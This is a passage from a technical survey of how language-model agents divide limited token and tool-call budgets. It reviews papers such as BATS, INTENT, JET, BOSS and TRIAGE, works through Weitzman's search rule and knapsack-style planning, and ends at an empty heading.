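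The tracker can also encourage wasted calls. *JET* (Choi, Han and Lee, 2026) tested it on questions about code repositories with a limit of 29 calls. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's calls per question rose from 18 to 26, and its score fell slightly. Ministral 3 8B hardly changed. Choi and colleagues attribute Qwen's increase to the guideline, which encouraged broad exploration when plenty of budget remained. The tracker shows the agent how much budget is left, but not whether it already has enough evidence.

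The balance also doesn't show how much the remaining work will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the record of a run so far, including its token use, and asked each to estimate what it would take to finish. In all four test environments, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent with such estimates can know its exact balance and still start work that it can't finish within the remaining budget.

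All these tests gave each task its own limit. With a shared budget, the agent also needs to know what the next call could achieve on other subtasks. The heat-pump agent might see that 20 searches remain and spend 12 of them on Poland, because that count doesn't reflect the value of searching for Portugal. Showing the agent the shadow price, or a separate allowance for each country, would give it some of that information.

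### Digging deeper or changing direction

Liu, Wang and colleagues built a fuller system, BATS, around the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can generate candidate answers and those that can test them. It records completed and failed steps in a branching plan to avoid repeating calls, and adjusts the plan as the budget shrinks.

When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each condition in the question. If every condition holds, it stores the answer. If several remain unverified but the lead looks promising and the budget allows, it keeps working on that lead. If it finds a contradiction, or the budget is too small to continue with that lead, it switches to another. It then replaces the old record with a short summary, so the model has fewer tokens to reread. BATS starts new attempts until it reaches one of the limits, and a model picks the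 best verified answer.

With up to 100 searches and 100 pages, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent and 14.6% with the tracker alone. A version that stopped at the first verified answer scored 18.7%. Removing the check from this version lowered its score to 15.4%, and removing the planning instead lowered it to 17.0%. Much of the full system's advantage therefore came from using budget that the ordinary agent left unused. BATS also beat majority voting when both made a similar number of calls, so the extra calls don't explain the whole advantage.

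### Hard spending limits

Some tools charge a fee per call, and the operator may not tolerate any overspending. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under a strict budget on 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 units per call. An agent that overspent scored zero on the task. Even when the models could see the prices and how much they had spent, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, on 12.4%.

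Their method, INTENT, reviews each call before the agent makes it:

1. A smaller model, trained on records of past tool calls, simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call would succeed.
2. For each planned call, it predicts the chance that the result will give the agent what it wants, and divides the price by that chance.
3. If the total, adjusted for how much risk the operator accepts, fits the remaining budget, the call goes ahead.
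4. Otherwise, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan and the predicted chances, so that it can choose again.

Dividing a tool call's cost by its chance of success accounts for retries. A web search that costs €1 and works 20% of the time costs €5 per success on average, while a €3 database query that works 75% of the time costs €4. This assumes each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. If Poland's register doesn't exist, every retry fails and the true cost has no limit.

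The table shows the share of tasks completed within budget.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Fixed quota of calls per tool | 46.4% | 57.7% |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

The last three methods block any call that would exceed the budget, and even fixed quotas clearly work better than showing the agent the prices. Liu, Tian and colleagues argue that quotas from a knapsack calculation fall short because they treat each call's value as independent of the other calls. For example, a search that finds the name of a database is useless if the agent has too little budget left to query it. An agent can still use a knapsack calculation if each option is a complete sequence of calls, but it has to know the sequences in advance.

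INTENT used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the agent without price information, and the 50-unit budget didn't count those tokens. It therefore suits expensive tools better than cheap searches. Prices were also random and unrelated to quality, so the test doesn't show how well INTENT would choose between a cheap, unreliable source and a more expensive, better one.

### Choosing between searching and answering

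Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, apply the value of information to each step of a search. The agent can search, break the question into parts, or answer. Ordinary code scores each option as

score = max(0, progress + structure − penalty) / cost

Progress is a model's estimate of how much the step would help. Structure covers signs such as missing links in the evidence or repeated searches. The penalty for searching or for splitting the question grows as the budget shrinks, and approximates the shadow price of the remaining calls and tokens. Other rules block some choices, such as answering too early.

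The tests used questions that require several facts, with limits ranging from one call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. Any run that exceeded a limit counted as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, the method scored best or tied for best in 9 of 16 combinations of dataset and budget, and beat BATS in 10. Its advantage was largest on the tighter budgets, where one wasted search uses up most of the budget.

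Fang and colleagues single out the budget penalty as the most important component, but its lead over the others is small. The full method averaged 0.52 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Removing the penalty lowered the average to 0.38, and removing any other component lowered it to between 0.40 and 0.41, about the same as the 0.41 for the search system the method builds on, from *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026). The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because these figures imply gains of 15–40% over that system on the four datasets, while a second comparison in the same paper gives 6–18%.

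After the search, a separate rule replaces the answer with a refined version only if the correction is low-risk and the evidence supports it, such as changing a yes to a no or completing a name. On Bamboogle, one of the four datasets, this raised the score from 0.51 to 0.56 at the largest budget without any further calls. The rule can't fix an answer if the search found the wrong documents. A larger budget didn't always help, since the same system scored 0.60 on Bamboogle with two calls and 300 tokens.

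### Training an agent to stop searching

Choi and colleagues trained agents to recognise when they had enough evidence. They made an agent answer after every tool call and scored each answer. Average scores levelled off while many runs continued. On one question, Qwen3-8B's answer after three calls scored higher than its final answer 26 calls later.

The JET method turns this into training data. It samples three answers after each tool call in a recorded run and finds the earliest point with the highest average score. It then replaces everything after that point with a short explanation of why the evidence is sufficient, followed by the best answer. Training gives the explanation five times the weight of other text because the decision to stop takes up so little of a long run.

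JET reduced tool calls by 11–33% and made the agents cheaper to run when the two 8-billion-parameter models trained on their own runs. Scores changed by about one point or less on 50- and 100-point scales. Having a stronger model judge the evidence after every call reduced calls by 16–26%, but that model's fees made the whole system more expensive than the original agent.

Training an agent on a stronger model's runs can make it search too much. After ordinary training on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark rose from 30.9 to 37.1 out of 50, while its number of calls rose from 18 to 23. It scored 35.9 with 17 calls when JET was applied to the same runs. The results cover only Python repositories and two small models, so a frontier agent may waste fewer calls or different ones.

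A builder can use the forced answers without training anything. The builder has the agent answer after each tool call on past tasks, then averages the scores at each step to get a response curve for tool calls. If the heat-pump agent's accuracy levels off after three searches per country, a fourth search for one country is rarely worth taking a search away from another. The average is a safer guide than the best stopping point in each run, which partly reflects luck, as the hindsight scores do.

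## Changing the plan as results arrive

The agent learns something about its current subtask, and sometimes about others, from each search, recheck or sample. It can then continue, switch to another subtask, return to the first one later, or stop. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, compares this to a chess player's choice with the clock running. The player can keep examining a favoured pawn move, study a bishop move instead, look for moves not yet considered, or play and save the time for later.

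The agent can use the shadow price to decide whether to continue a subtask. It should continue only if the next step's expected gain is greater than what the same tokens would achieve elsewhere. Suppose the heat-pump agent has used 8,000 tokens looking for Poland's official figure, and 1,000 tokens would produce 0.03 correct answers on other countries. If another search would use 4,000 tokens and has only a 10% chance of correcting the figure, the agent should switch, because those tokens would produce 0.12 correct answers elsewhere. If it has already found the right table and needs 2,000 tokens to read it, with a 60% chance of correcting the figure, it should continue, because those tokens would produce only 0.06 correct answers elsewhere.

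The 8,000 tokens appear in neither calculation because no choice can recover them. Only their results matter. Failed searches lower the chance that the next one succeeds, while partial progress reduces the work left. An agent wastes tokens if it keeps searching to justify the tokens it has already used, or if it abandons a nearly finished search because it has exceeded its original estimate.

Returning later makes sense when another result could change a subtask's prospects. For example, the agent might leave Poland until it knows how the trade association defines a heat pump. It should save a short note of what it has tried so that it doesn't have to reread its earlier work. When a revision uses fewer tokens than planned, the shadow price falls, and a revision the agent rejected earlier may become worthwhile. The agent should stop when no remaining revision has a positive net value, even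 if it has tokens left.

An agent can estimate the gain from continuing a line of work from its recent progress, but it has to account for the tokens that progress used. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, prove how badly an agent can do if it ignores this. Suppose ten lines of work make equal progress per step, but each step uses one unit of budget on one line and ten units on the others. With a large budget, an agent that ignores this difference may achieve no more than about 20% of the possible improvement. Their system, CostAda, searches for better programs and gives less credit to improvements that used more of the budget. It also tries neglected lines less often as the budget runs down, because little would remain to develop them. CostAda had the best final results in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, and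 in 13 of them it matched the best rival's final result with at most half the budget.

### Weitzman's rule

Sometimes the agent needs only one good result and has several ways to look for it, such as different designs for the same function. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes this as a set of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize x, whose probabilities are known in advance. The searcher can open any number of boxes but keeps only the best prize.

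Each box has a reservation value z, defined by

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c

A box's reservation value is the amount z at which a searcher already holding a prize worth z would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth at least as much as every remaining reservation value.

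Suppose two options cost 1 each to try. The safer one yields 10 with probability 0.5, the long shot yields 20 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise yield nothing. For an option that yields R with probability p, the formula gives a reservation value of z = R − c/p, which is 8 for the safer option and 10 for the long shot. The agent should therefore try the long shot first, even though the safer option alone is worth 4 on average after its cost and the long shot alone is worth 1.

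If the agent starts with the long shot, it succeeds 10% of the time and stops. Otherwise it pays for the safer option, which yields 5 on average:

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) − 1 = 4.6

If the agent starts with the safer option, it gets 10 half the time. Trying the long shot would then add 1 on average, exactly its cost, so the agent can stop. In the other half, it tries the long shot for an average net gain of 1:

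0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 4.5

The long shot goes first because a payoff of 20 ends the search. An option's reservation value doesn't depend on how badly it can turn out, since the agent can always try something else. In Weitzman's example, the research project that should go first is more expensive, slower and riskier than the other, and has a lower average payoff. The benefit is again small, since starting with that project raises the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3.

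*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, gives a quick way to value the whole search before starting. The builder caps each payoff at its option's reservation value, then calculates the expected value of the highest capped payoff. In the example, the highest capped payoff is 10 with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it is 8 with probability 0.5, so the expected value is again 4.6.

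When every option would produce the same result, such as a working repair, the agent should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per token. If a patch works 30% of the time and uses 2,000 tokens, and a rewrite works 60% of the time and uses 6,000, the agent should try the patch first.

### When the rule fails for language models

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the searcher can return to an earlier prize. An agent can do this if it saves its drafts, but several of the other assumptions often fail.

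The agent may not have enough budget to try every option. If it can make only one attempt in the example, it should choose the safer option, worth 4, over the long shot, worth 1. Options can also expire, for example when a later step needs an answer by a certain time. According to *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026), Weitzman's rule can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best strategy when options expire.

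The rule assumes independent payoffs, but attempts by the same model tend to share errors, so one failure makes the next more likely. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) deals with this by recalculating the reservation values after each result. The agent may also not know the probabilities. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats repeated samples from a model as identical boxes, and the agent learns about their payoffs only by opening them. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) gives a method for learning reservation values to choose which of several models to query next.

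A more basic problem is that, without a test suite or a good scorer, the agent can't tell how good its answer is. It may have to spend some of its budget on a check or commit to an answer it hasn't verified. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize, and each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ. With two boxes and γ = 0.8, the agent should commit if it is more than 80% sure and check otherwise. The paper uses γ as the threshold for any number of boxes, but this can lead to too much checking. If γ is 0.5 and three boxes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the rule tells the agent to check, even though committing to the first box has an expected reward of 0.4 and checking it first has only 0.35.

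Finally, the rule applies only when the best result is all that counts. Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that it doesn't cover payoffs that depend on everything the searcher finds. The heat-pump agent could use the rule to choose among sources for Poland's figure, but not to divide its budget among twenty countries whose figures all matter.

### What adapting can gain over a fixed plan

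In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) measure the benefit of adapting the plan when the agent doesn't know how much of the budget each task will use. In their model, each task has a known value, but the agent learns how much budget it uses only by doing it. Work ends when a task exceeds the remaining budget, and that task earns nothing.

In one of their examples, restated in tokens, the budget is 10,000 and each completed task is worth 1. Task A is equally likely to use 2,000 or 6,000 tokens, task B always uses 8,000, and task C is equally likely to use 4,000 or 9,000. The best fixed order completes 1.5 tasks on average. An adaptive agent starts with A, then chooses B if A used 2,000 tokens and C if it used 6,000. It completes 1.75 tasks on average, or 17% more.

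Dean and colleagues give a simple method for finding a fixed order and prove that this order achieves at least a quarter of the best adaptive strategy's value. This bound covers the worst case. In their two small examples, adapting increases the value by 17% and 25%. A fixed plan can therefore be a reasonable choice when adapting would use much of the budget.

However, the bound assumes that the agent can't abandon a task once it has started. Suppose each of twenty tasks is equally likely to need almost no tokens or slightly more than the whole budget. An agent that must finish what it starts completes about one task on average, because the first large task uses up the budget. If the agent can recognise large tasks early and cancel them, it completes about ten. Cancelling large tasks can matter much more than choosing a good order, so there is good reason to put a token limit on every subtask.

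The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent, so it doesn't cover a case where confirming the trade association's definition changes the expected gains for four other countries.

### Training a model to skip problems

The agent may have to take its tasks in a fixed order and decide whether to attempt or skip each one. Let b be the remaining budget and V(b) the best expected score from all the later tasks with that budget. If the current task has a probability p of earning a point and uses s tokens, the agent should attempt it only if

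p + E[V(b − s)] > V(b)

The fall in V is the opportunity cost. Suppose 512 tokens remain and the current problem would use 400 for a 5% chance of success. Two later problems need 200 tokens each and have success rates of 40% and 60%. Attempting the current problem leaves too few tokens for either later one, so the expected score is 0.05, compared with 1.0 for skipping it.

*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to make this choice. Each test contained an easy, a medium and a hard mathematics problem, and the model could see all three but had to answer them in the order given. The whole test had a single limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens. The "hard" tests put difficult problems early, where they could use up the tokens needed for easier ones.

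In the first stage of training, the model learned to write a length tag before each solution, predicting whether it would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth tag meant it would skip the problem. The researchers based the length tags on actual token use and assigned the skip tag to problems the model failed in every sample. The second stage used reinforcement learning on whole papers with 1,024 tokens. The model earned a point for each correct answer whose length tag was also correct.

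The table shows average scores out of 3 on the hard papers.

| Version of the model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| First stage, without cost tags | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| First stage, with cost tags | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both stages, without cost tags | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Both stages, with cost tags | 0.93 | 1.12 |

With 512 tokens, the fully trained model outscored the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.49 without special training. The cost tags raised the score at 512 tokens but slightly lowered it at 1,024, probably because reinforcement learning took place only at 1,024 tokens. Without the tags, reinforcement learning raised the score at 1,024 tokens but lowered it at 512, which suggests that the model learned habits suited to the larger budget. The tags seem to have helped it adapt to the smaller one.

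Much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.93 probably came from things other than better allocation. With 4,096 tokens, when the limit should rarely matter, the trained model still scored 1.13 and the untrained one 0.64, so training must also have made the model better at producing correct answers. Putting the easiest problem first also raised the untrained model's score at 512 tokens from 0.15 to 0.55, so a builder who can reorder the subtasks should try that before training a model.

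The small model could also skip hard problems without losing much, because it rarely solved them. Even after training, it solved only about 11% of the first problems on hard papers at 512 tokens. A frontier model that could solve all three would lose more by skipping one. Zhao and colleagues also note that a skip is final, so the model can't try a problem briefly and then reconsider. They didn't test tools or problems that depend on each other.

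### Generating, comparing or returning an answer

Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, study a similar choice within a single question. After each sampled answer, their system can return the most common answer, generate another, or spend the remaining tokens comparing the answers it already has. According to the paper, it decides as follows:

1. If at least 70% of the answers agree and the leader is at least two votes ahead, it returns the leader.
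2. If the last four samples produced at most one new answer, at least two answers are competing and the budget allows a comparison, it starts comparing.
3. Otherwise, it generates another answer if the budget allows, or returns the most common one if it doesn't.

In a comparison, the same model reads two solutions in random order and chooses one, with up to three votes per pair. Before every call, ordinary code adds the prompt's length to the maximum output length. The call runs only if that total fits within the remaining budget, so the system can't exceed the budget.

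BOSS had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and budget. With Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 tokens per question, it averaged 60.5% across four tests. A fixed division between generating and comparing, tuned on separate questions, scored 59.3%, so adapting the division gained 1.2 points.

Most of the benefit came from comparing answers. A simple vote over the same samples scored 58.4%. When the vote was wrong but a right answer was among the samples, comparing answers recovered it 25.1% of the time. The comparison replaced a right answer with a wrong one 2.2% of the time.

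BOSS tends to use nearly all of its allowance, averaging 3,947 of the 4,000 tokens. When Chang and colleagues matched average token use at about 2,500, BOSS scored 58.4%, slightly below the 58.6% for a simpler method that samples until the answers agree. BOSS scored higher than the simpler method at about 3,100 and 3,850 tokens.

An agent with a shared budget may gain more by spending the last tokens for each question elsewhere. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens improved accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens used. Raising it from 4,000 to 8,000 gained about 0.5 points per 1,000, and almost all the extra tokens went to comparisons. If 1,000 tokens spent elsewhere would yield 0.01 more correct answers, equivalent to 1 percentage point on one question, only the first increase is worthwhile.

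Builders should also test the stopping rule before copying it. On GSM8K, a single attempt was right 84.5% of the time, so the first two samples should usually agree and trigger an early return. But only 3.5% of all runs ended by agreement at the 4,000-token limit, so Chang and colleagues probably ran a different rule from the one they describe. Early returns matter more with a shared budget because the saved tokens can go to other questions.

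### The cost of deciding

Deciding what to do next also uses computation. Sezener notes that finding the best sequence of computations can be harder than solving the original problem. An agent that always searches for the best sequence is therefore likely to do worse than one that never deliberates about what to do next, though a little deliberation can work better than either.

Planning first can lower scores when the budget is tight. When Zhao and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen model to assess all three problems and write a plan before solving any, its score on hard papers fell from 0.15 to 0.05 at 512 tokens and from 0.49 to 0.28 at 1,024. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to decide at each step whether to write a new plan or keep the old one.

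A builder can treat replanning as another revision. If it uses m tokens, has a probability q of changing the next choice, and improves the result by g when it does, it is worthwhile only if

q · g > λm

where λ is the shadow price per token. Suppose replanning uses 1,500 tokens and λ is 0.03 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, so replanning has to gain more than 0.045. After a routine result, it might have a 10% chance of improving the next choice by 0.2, which is worth only 0.02. After the agent confirms that the trade association counts air conditioners, the chance might be 50%, and replanning is worth 0.10.

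The agent should therefore use ordinary code to update the remaining budget, recalculate the expected gains and rerank the subtasks after every result, which uses almost no tokens. The model should write a new plan only when something happens that the code can't handle, such as a result that affects several subtasks, a revision that uses twice the expected tokens, or two failures in a row with the same approach. Having the model replan between each of the heat-pump agent's five revisions would use 6,000 tokens, or 12% of the agent's budget.

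### How much to hold in reserve

The agent needs one reserve for delivering its results and another for revisions that exceed their estimates. It should never spend the first on revisions, because a truncated final report could waste all the earlier work. Before each model call, code should check that the remaining budget covers the prompt, the longest allowed output and the final report. Some steps also need budget for a follow-up. CostAda asks a model for advice only if enough budget would remain to test the suggestions, and a research agent should likewise start a search only if it would have enough left to read the results.

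The second reserve depends on how much token use varies. If n revisions remain and the token use of each has a standard deviation of s, independently of the others, a reserve of about

1.3 · s · √n

covers their combined overrun roughly 90% of the time. Suppose each revision of a country uses 10,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000. Four revisions need 40,000 tokens plus a reserve of 7,800, which leaves 2,200 of the 50,000 for the final report. The agent should therefore plan four revisions at first, and treat the fifth as optional.

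The second reserve shrinks as the work proceeds. After two revisions, the agent needs only about 5,500 tokens to cover the other two. If all four finish after 36,000 tokens, it can start the fifth with a hard limit of 12,000 and still have 2,000 for the report. The formula gives too small a reserve if the estimates are all wrong in the same direction, which is a risk because models often underestimate the tokens the remaining work will need. In the extreme case where every revision overruns by the same amount, n replaces √n in the formula and the reserve for four revisions doubles to 15,600 tokens.

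## Testing a plan made before the work starts

An agent that hands out all its subtasks at once can't correct the plan later. It has to forecast which subtasks will succeed and how many tokens each will use, then decide which to attempt, in what order, and how much of the budget to give each. Accuracy scores don't measure this planning ability when every question has its own budget.

Calibration scores don't measure how well an agent plans its budget. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens and four problems. It has a 90% chance of solving the first, which takes 9,000 tokens, and a 60% chance of solving each of the others, which take 3,000 each. Even if its confidence in all four is exactly right, starting with the surest problem uses nearly the whole budget and yields 0.9 correct answers on average. Attempting the other three instead yields 1.8. To find the better plan, the agent has to forecast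 how many tokens each problem will take and compare the problems with each other. The contracts in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues didn't require this, since accepting one didn't reduce the budget for the next.

An early forecast can be as good as a late one. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Forecasts made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a review of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. The agents were overconfident at every stage, and some predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

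### How TRIAGE works

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, test the whole plan in four steps:

1. The model attempts every problem once, in a separate session. The researchers record whether it was right and how many output tokens it used.
2. They divide the problems into pools, most of them with 30 problems, and set each pool's budget as a fraction of the tokens the model used on it. At half budget, a model that used 200,000 tokens on a pool gets 100,000.
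3. The model sees the problems and the budget, but not its earlier results. It returns one ordered list of the problems it would attempt, with a token allocation for each.
4. Ordinary code works out from the recorded runs how many points the plan would have earned.

Every problem is worth one point, because giving harder problems more points would reveal which ones are hard. The budget is tied to the model's own token use so that a model doesn't lose points just for writing at length.

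The code scores each plan twice. When allocations are advisory, each problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded run, whatever the plan allocated. Work stops at the first problem that doesn't fit in the remaining budget, even if a later one would. When allocations are binding, a problem earns its point only if the model solved it in the recorded run and the allocation covers the tokens that run used. The whole allocation comes out of the budget whether or not the problem earns its point.

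Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens and the model solved three problems using 5,000, 4,000 and 800 tokens. Its plan allocates them 2,000, 3,000 and 1,000. If the allocations are advisory, all three solutions fit within the budget and the plan earns three points. If they are binding, only the third problem has enough tokens, so the plan earns one point, even though it left 4,000 tokens unassigned.

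### Triage efficiency and regret

A raw score depends on how hard the pool is, so Al Nazi and Roy Dipta compare it with two others. The oracle knows every recorded outcome and cost and solves the resulting knapsack problem. Since all problems are worth the same, it simply takes the ones the model solved, starting with the cheapest, until the budget runs out. The random score is the average of 1,000 random orders. Then

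efficiency = (plan − random) / (oracle − random)

regret = (oracle − plan) / oracle

Suppose the oracle scores 10, a random order scores 6 and the plan scores 7. The plan's efficiency is 0.25, because it achieves a quarter of the possible improvement over a random order. Its regret is 0.3, because it scores 30% less than the oracle. A plan that scores 2 has an efficiency of −1 and a regret of 0.8.

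Negative efficiency values are hard to compare because efficiency has no fixed minimum. A plan that scores nothing has an efficiency of −1 if a random order earns half the oracle's points and −3 if a random order earns three quarters of them, but its regret is 1 in both cases.

### Results for 20 models

The study covers 30 configurations of 20 models, ten of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Its 1,299 problems come from AIME, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HLE. Most of the models are small or mid-sized, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would plan.

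At half budget with advisory allocations, efficiency averaged 0.10, so the models' choices were only slightly better than a random order. Regret averaged 0.50, which means the plans earned about half the oracle's points. With binding allocations, efficiency averaged −0.60 and regret averaged 0.88, so the plans earned about an eighth of the oracle's points. Binding allocations lowered efficiency in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and benchmark.

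The full budget is large enough to cover every problem, so a plan that listed them all would match the oracle when allocations are advisory. Regret still averaged 0.29 because the models left out problems they had solved. When allocations were binding, average regret was 0.82.

The table shows efficiency at half budget for four of the configurations, from a single set of plans. The first number in each cell is for advisory allocations and the second is for binding ones.

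| Configuration | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, standard | 0.76 / −0.71 | 0.68 / −0.82 | 0.88 / −0.62 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.5, standard | 0.23 / −0.96 | 0.22 / −0.90 | 0.77 / −0.94 | 0.54 / 0.09 |
| GPT-5 Mini, extended reasoning | −0.02 / −0.53 | 0.21 / −0.56 | −0.44 / −0.64 | 0.28 / −0.62 |

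GLM was good at choosing and ordering problems on all four benchmarks, but its allocations lost most of the benefit on three of them. Gemini without extended reasoning was the only configuration with positive binding efficiency on every benchmark. Kimi's choices were good on programming problems but much less so on science, so builders can't assume a model that plans well in one field will plan well in another.

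Larger models didn't always plan better. Among the Qwen 3.5 models without extended reasoning, advisory efficiency rose on all four benchmarks as model size increased from 4 to 9 to 27 billion parameters, but the older Qwen 2.5 models showed no such trend.

Individual figures in the table are less reliable than the averages. AIME provided only two pools per configuration. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked for new plans, the ranking of configurations by advisory efficiency changed, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between runs, but the average gap between advisory and binding efficiency was stable, at 0.68 to 0.72.

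### Poor allocations or poor choices?

A plan can lose points because it picks the wrong problems or because it gives the right ones too few tokens. To separate these two causes, the researchers took 1,143 half-budget plans, kept the problems and their order, and replaced only the token allocations.

| Allocation | Average efficiency | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 | 0% |
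| Equal shares, binding | −0.13 | 57% |
| Recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 | 89% |
| Advisory | 0.21 | 100% |

The same choices could therefore have earned far more points from the same budget. An agent doesn't know in advance how much of the budget each subtask will use, but equal shares require no forecast. A builder who has to enforce limits could let the model choose and order the subtasks, then have ordinary code divide the budget equally among them.

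Equal shares helped because the models allocated too little themselves. Their allocations fell short of the recorded usage for 80% of the chosen problems, typically by a factor of four. As a result, the plans earned points on 5% of all problems when allocations were binding, compared with 17% when they were advisory.

The models might have allocated little to problems they expected to fail. To test this, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta built pools of only problems the model had already solved. In ten configurations at half budget, the models still allocated too little to 79% of the problems they chose, and half of their allocations were below 48% of the amount recorded when the model solved the problem. Median efficiency was 0.21 with advisory allocations and −1.69 with binding ones.

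The −1.69 is lower than the −0.92 for ordinary pools, but this doesn't show that the models planned worse. When every problem is solvable, a random order wastes nothing on failures and comes closer to the oracle, so a plan that scores nothing gets a lower efficiency. The models were also weak at ranking problems by how much of the budget each would use. They put the problem that used less first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order.

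### How much the binding scores prove

The binding score assumes that the model would write the same answer whatever its allocation. If the recorded run used 4,000 tokens, an allocation of 3,900 gets no credit, even though a model that knew about the limit might have written a shorter answer that was still correct.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by having three models without extended reasoning solve the problems each had chosen again. They prompted each model to finish within the allocation from its own full-budget plan, but did not cut it off if it went over.

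| Model | Right in the recorded run | Right when told its allocation | Stayed within the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 16.2% | 36.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.4% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.8% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

The objection is partly right, because the three models answered differently when they knew the allocation and were correct more often. But a hard limit would still have cut off between 63% and 94% of their answers, so their low binding scores are not just a product of scoring old runs.

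GLM's results on AIME are an exception. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, and it stayed within its allocation on 46% of the problems. It was both right and within its allocation on between 7% and 46% of them, depending on how those two groups overlap, so scoring from recorded runs may have badly understated what it could do. The recorded runs were also capped at 4,096 output tokens on these problems. Some may have failed because they reached that cap, which shorter answers would have avoided.

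The random baseline is a bigger problem for the negative scores. Only the advisory rule applies to random orders, so they never lose a point because an allocation is too small. An efficiency of −0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the models planned worse than chance under binding limits. A fairer baseline would give random orders equal shares and apply the binding rule to them too.

The same problem makes planning look much worse as the budget grows. Kimi's binding efficiency on LiveCodeBench was −0.34 with a quarter of the full budget, −0.94 with half and −2.79 with three quarters. If a random order earns a quarter, half and three quarters of the oracle's points at those budgets, a plan that scores nothing has an efficiency of −0.33, −1 and −3. Kimi's results are close to these values, so its plans probably earned almost nothing at any of the three budgets.

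The models also didn't know that their allocations could act as limits. The prompt asked for an estimate of the tokens each problem would need, and a good estimate of typical use is too low about half the time. A warning might have led the models to add a margin. The prompt also required the estimates to fit within the budget, and at half budget the models listed more than two thirds of the problems. If those problems needed an average number of tokens, fitting them in would require cutting each estimate by about a quarter, which is far less than the typical shortfall.

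One recorded run is a noisy measure of whether a model can solve a problem. In repeated runs, all three attempts agreed on 83% of problems, so for the other 17% the recorded outcome was partly luck. The oracle uses the recorded outcomes, including that luck, as the hindsight scores for tool calls did, so even a planner given every problem's true chance of success would have some regret. In a small follow-up experiment, new runs beat the oracle's score in three of six pools. Token use varied less, with a standard deviation of 13% of the average, so chance can't explain allocations that were too small by a factor of four.

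Independent evidence supports the finding that models underestimate their token use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to forecast the tokens they would need to fix each of 500 software bugs. The models could inspect the code first, and their forecasts didn't have to add up to a budget. All eight still underestimated, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was never above 0.39. Two older Claude models also used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2's forecast used less than 6% as many tokens as its task.

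Bai and colleagues also found that input tokens accounted for most of the cost, because an agent rereads its growing record at every step. They found that most models predicted input less accurately than output. TRIAGE counts only the output tokens used for solving, so it leaves out much of what an agent has to budget for.

Two of TRIAGE's conclusions hold despite these objections. The models' choices were on average only a little better than a random order, and their token allocations were much too low. The size of the loss under real limits is less certain, because the re-solving experiment covered three models and didn't enforce the allocations.

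### Questions that have no answer

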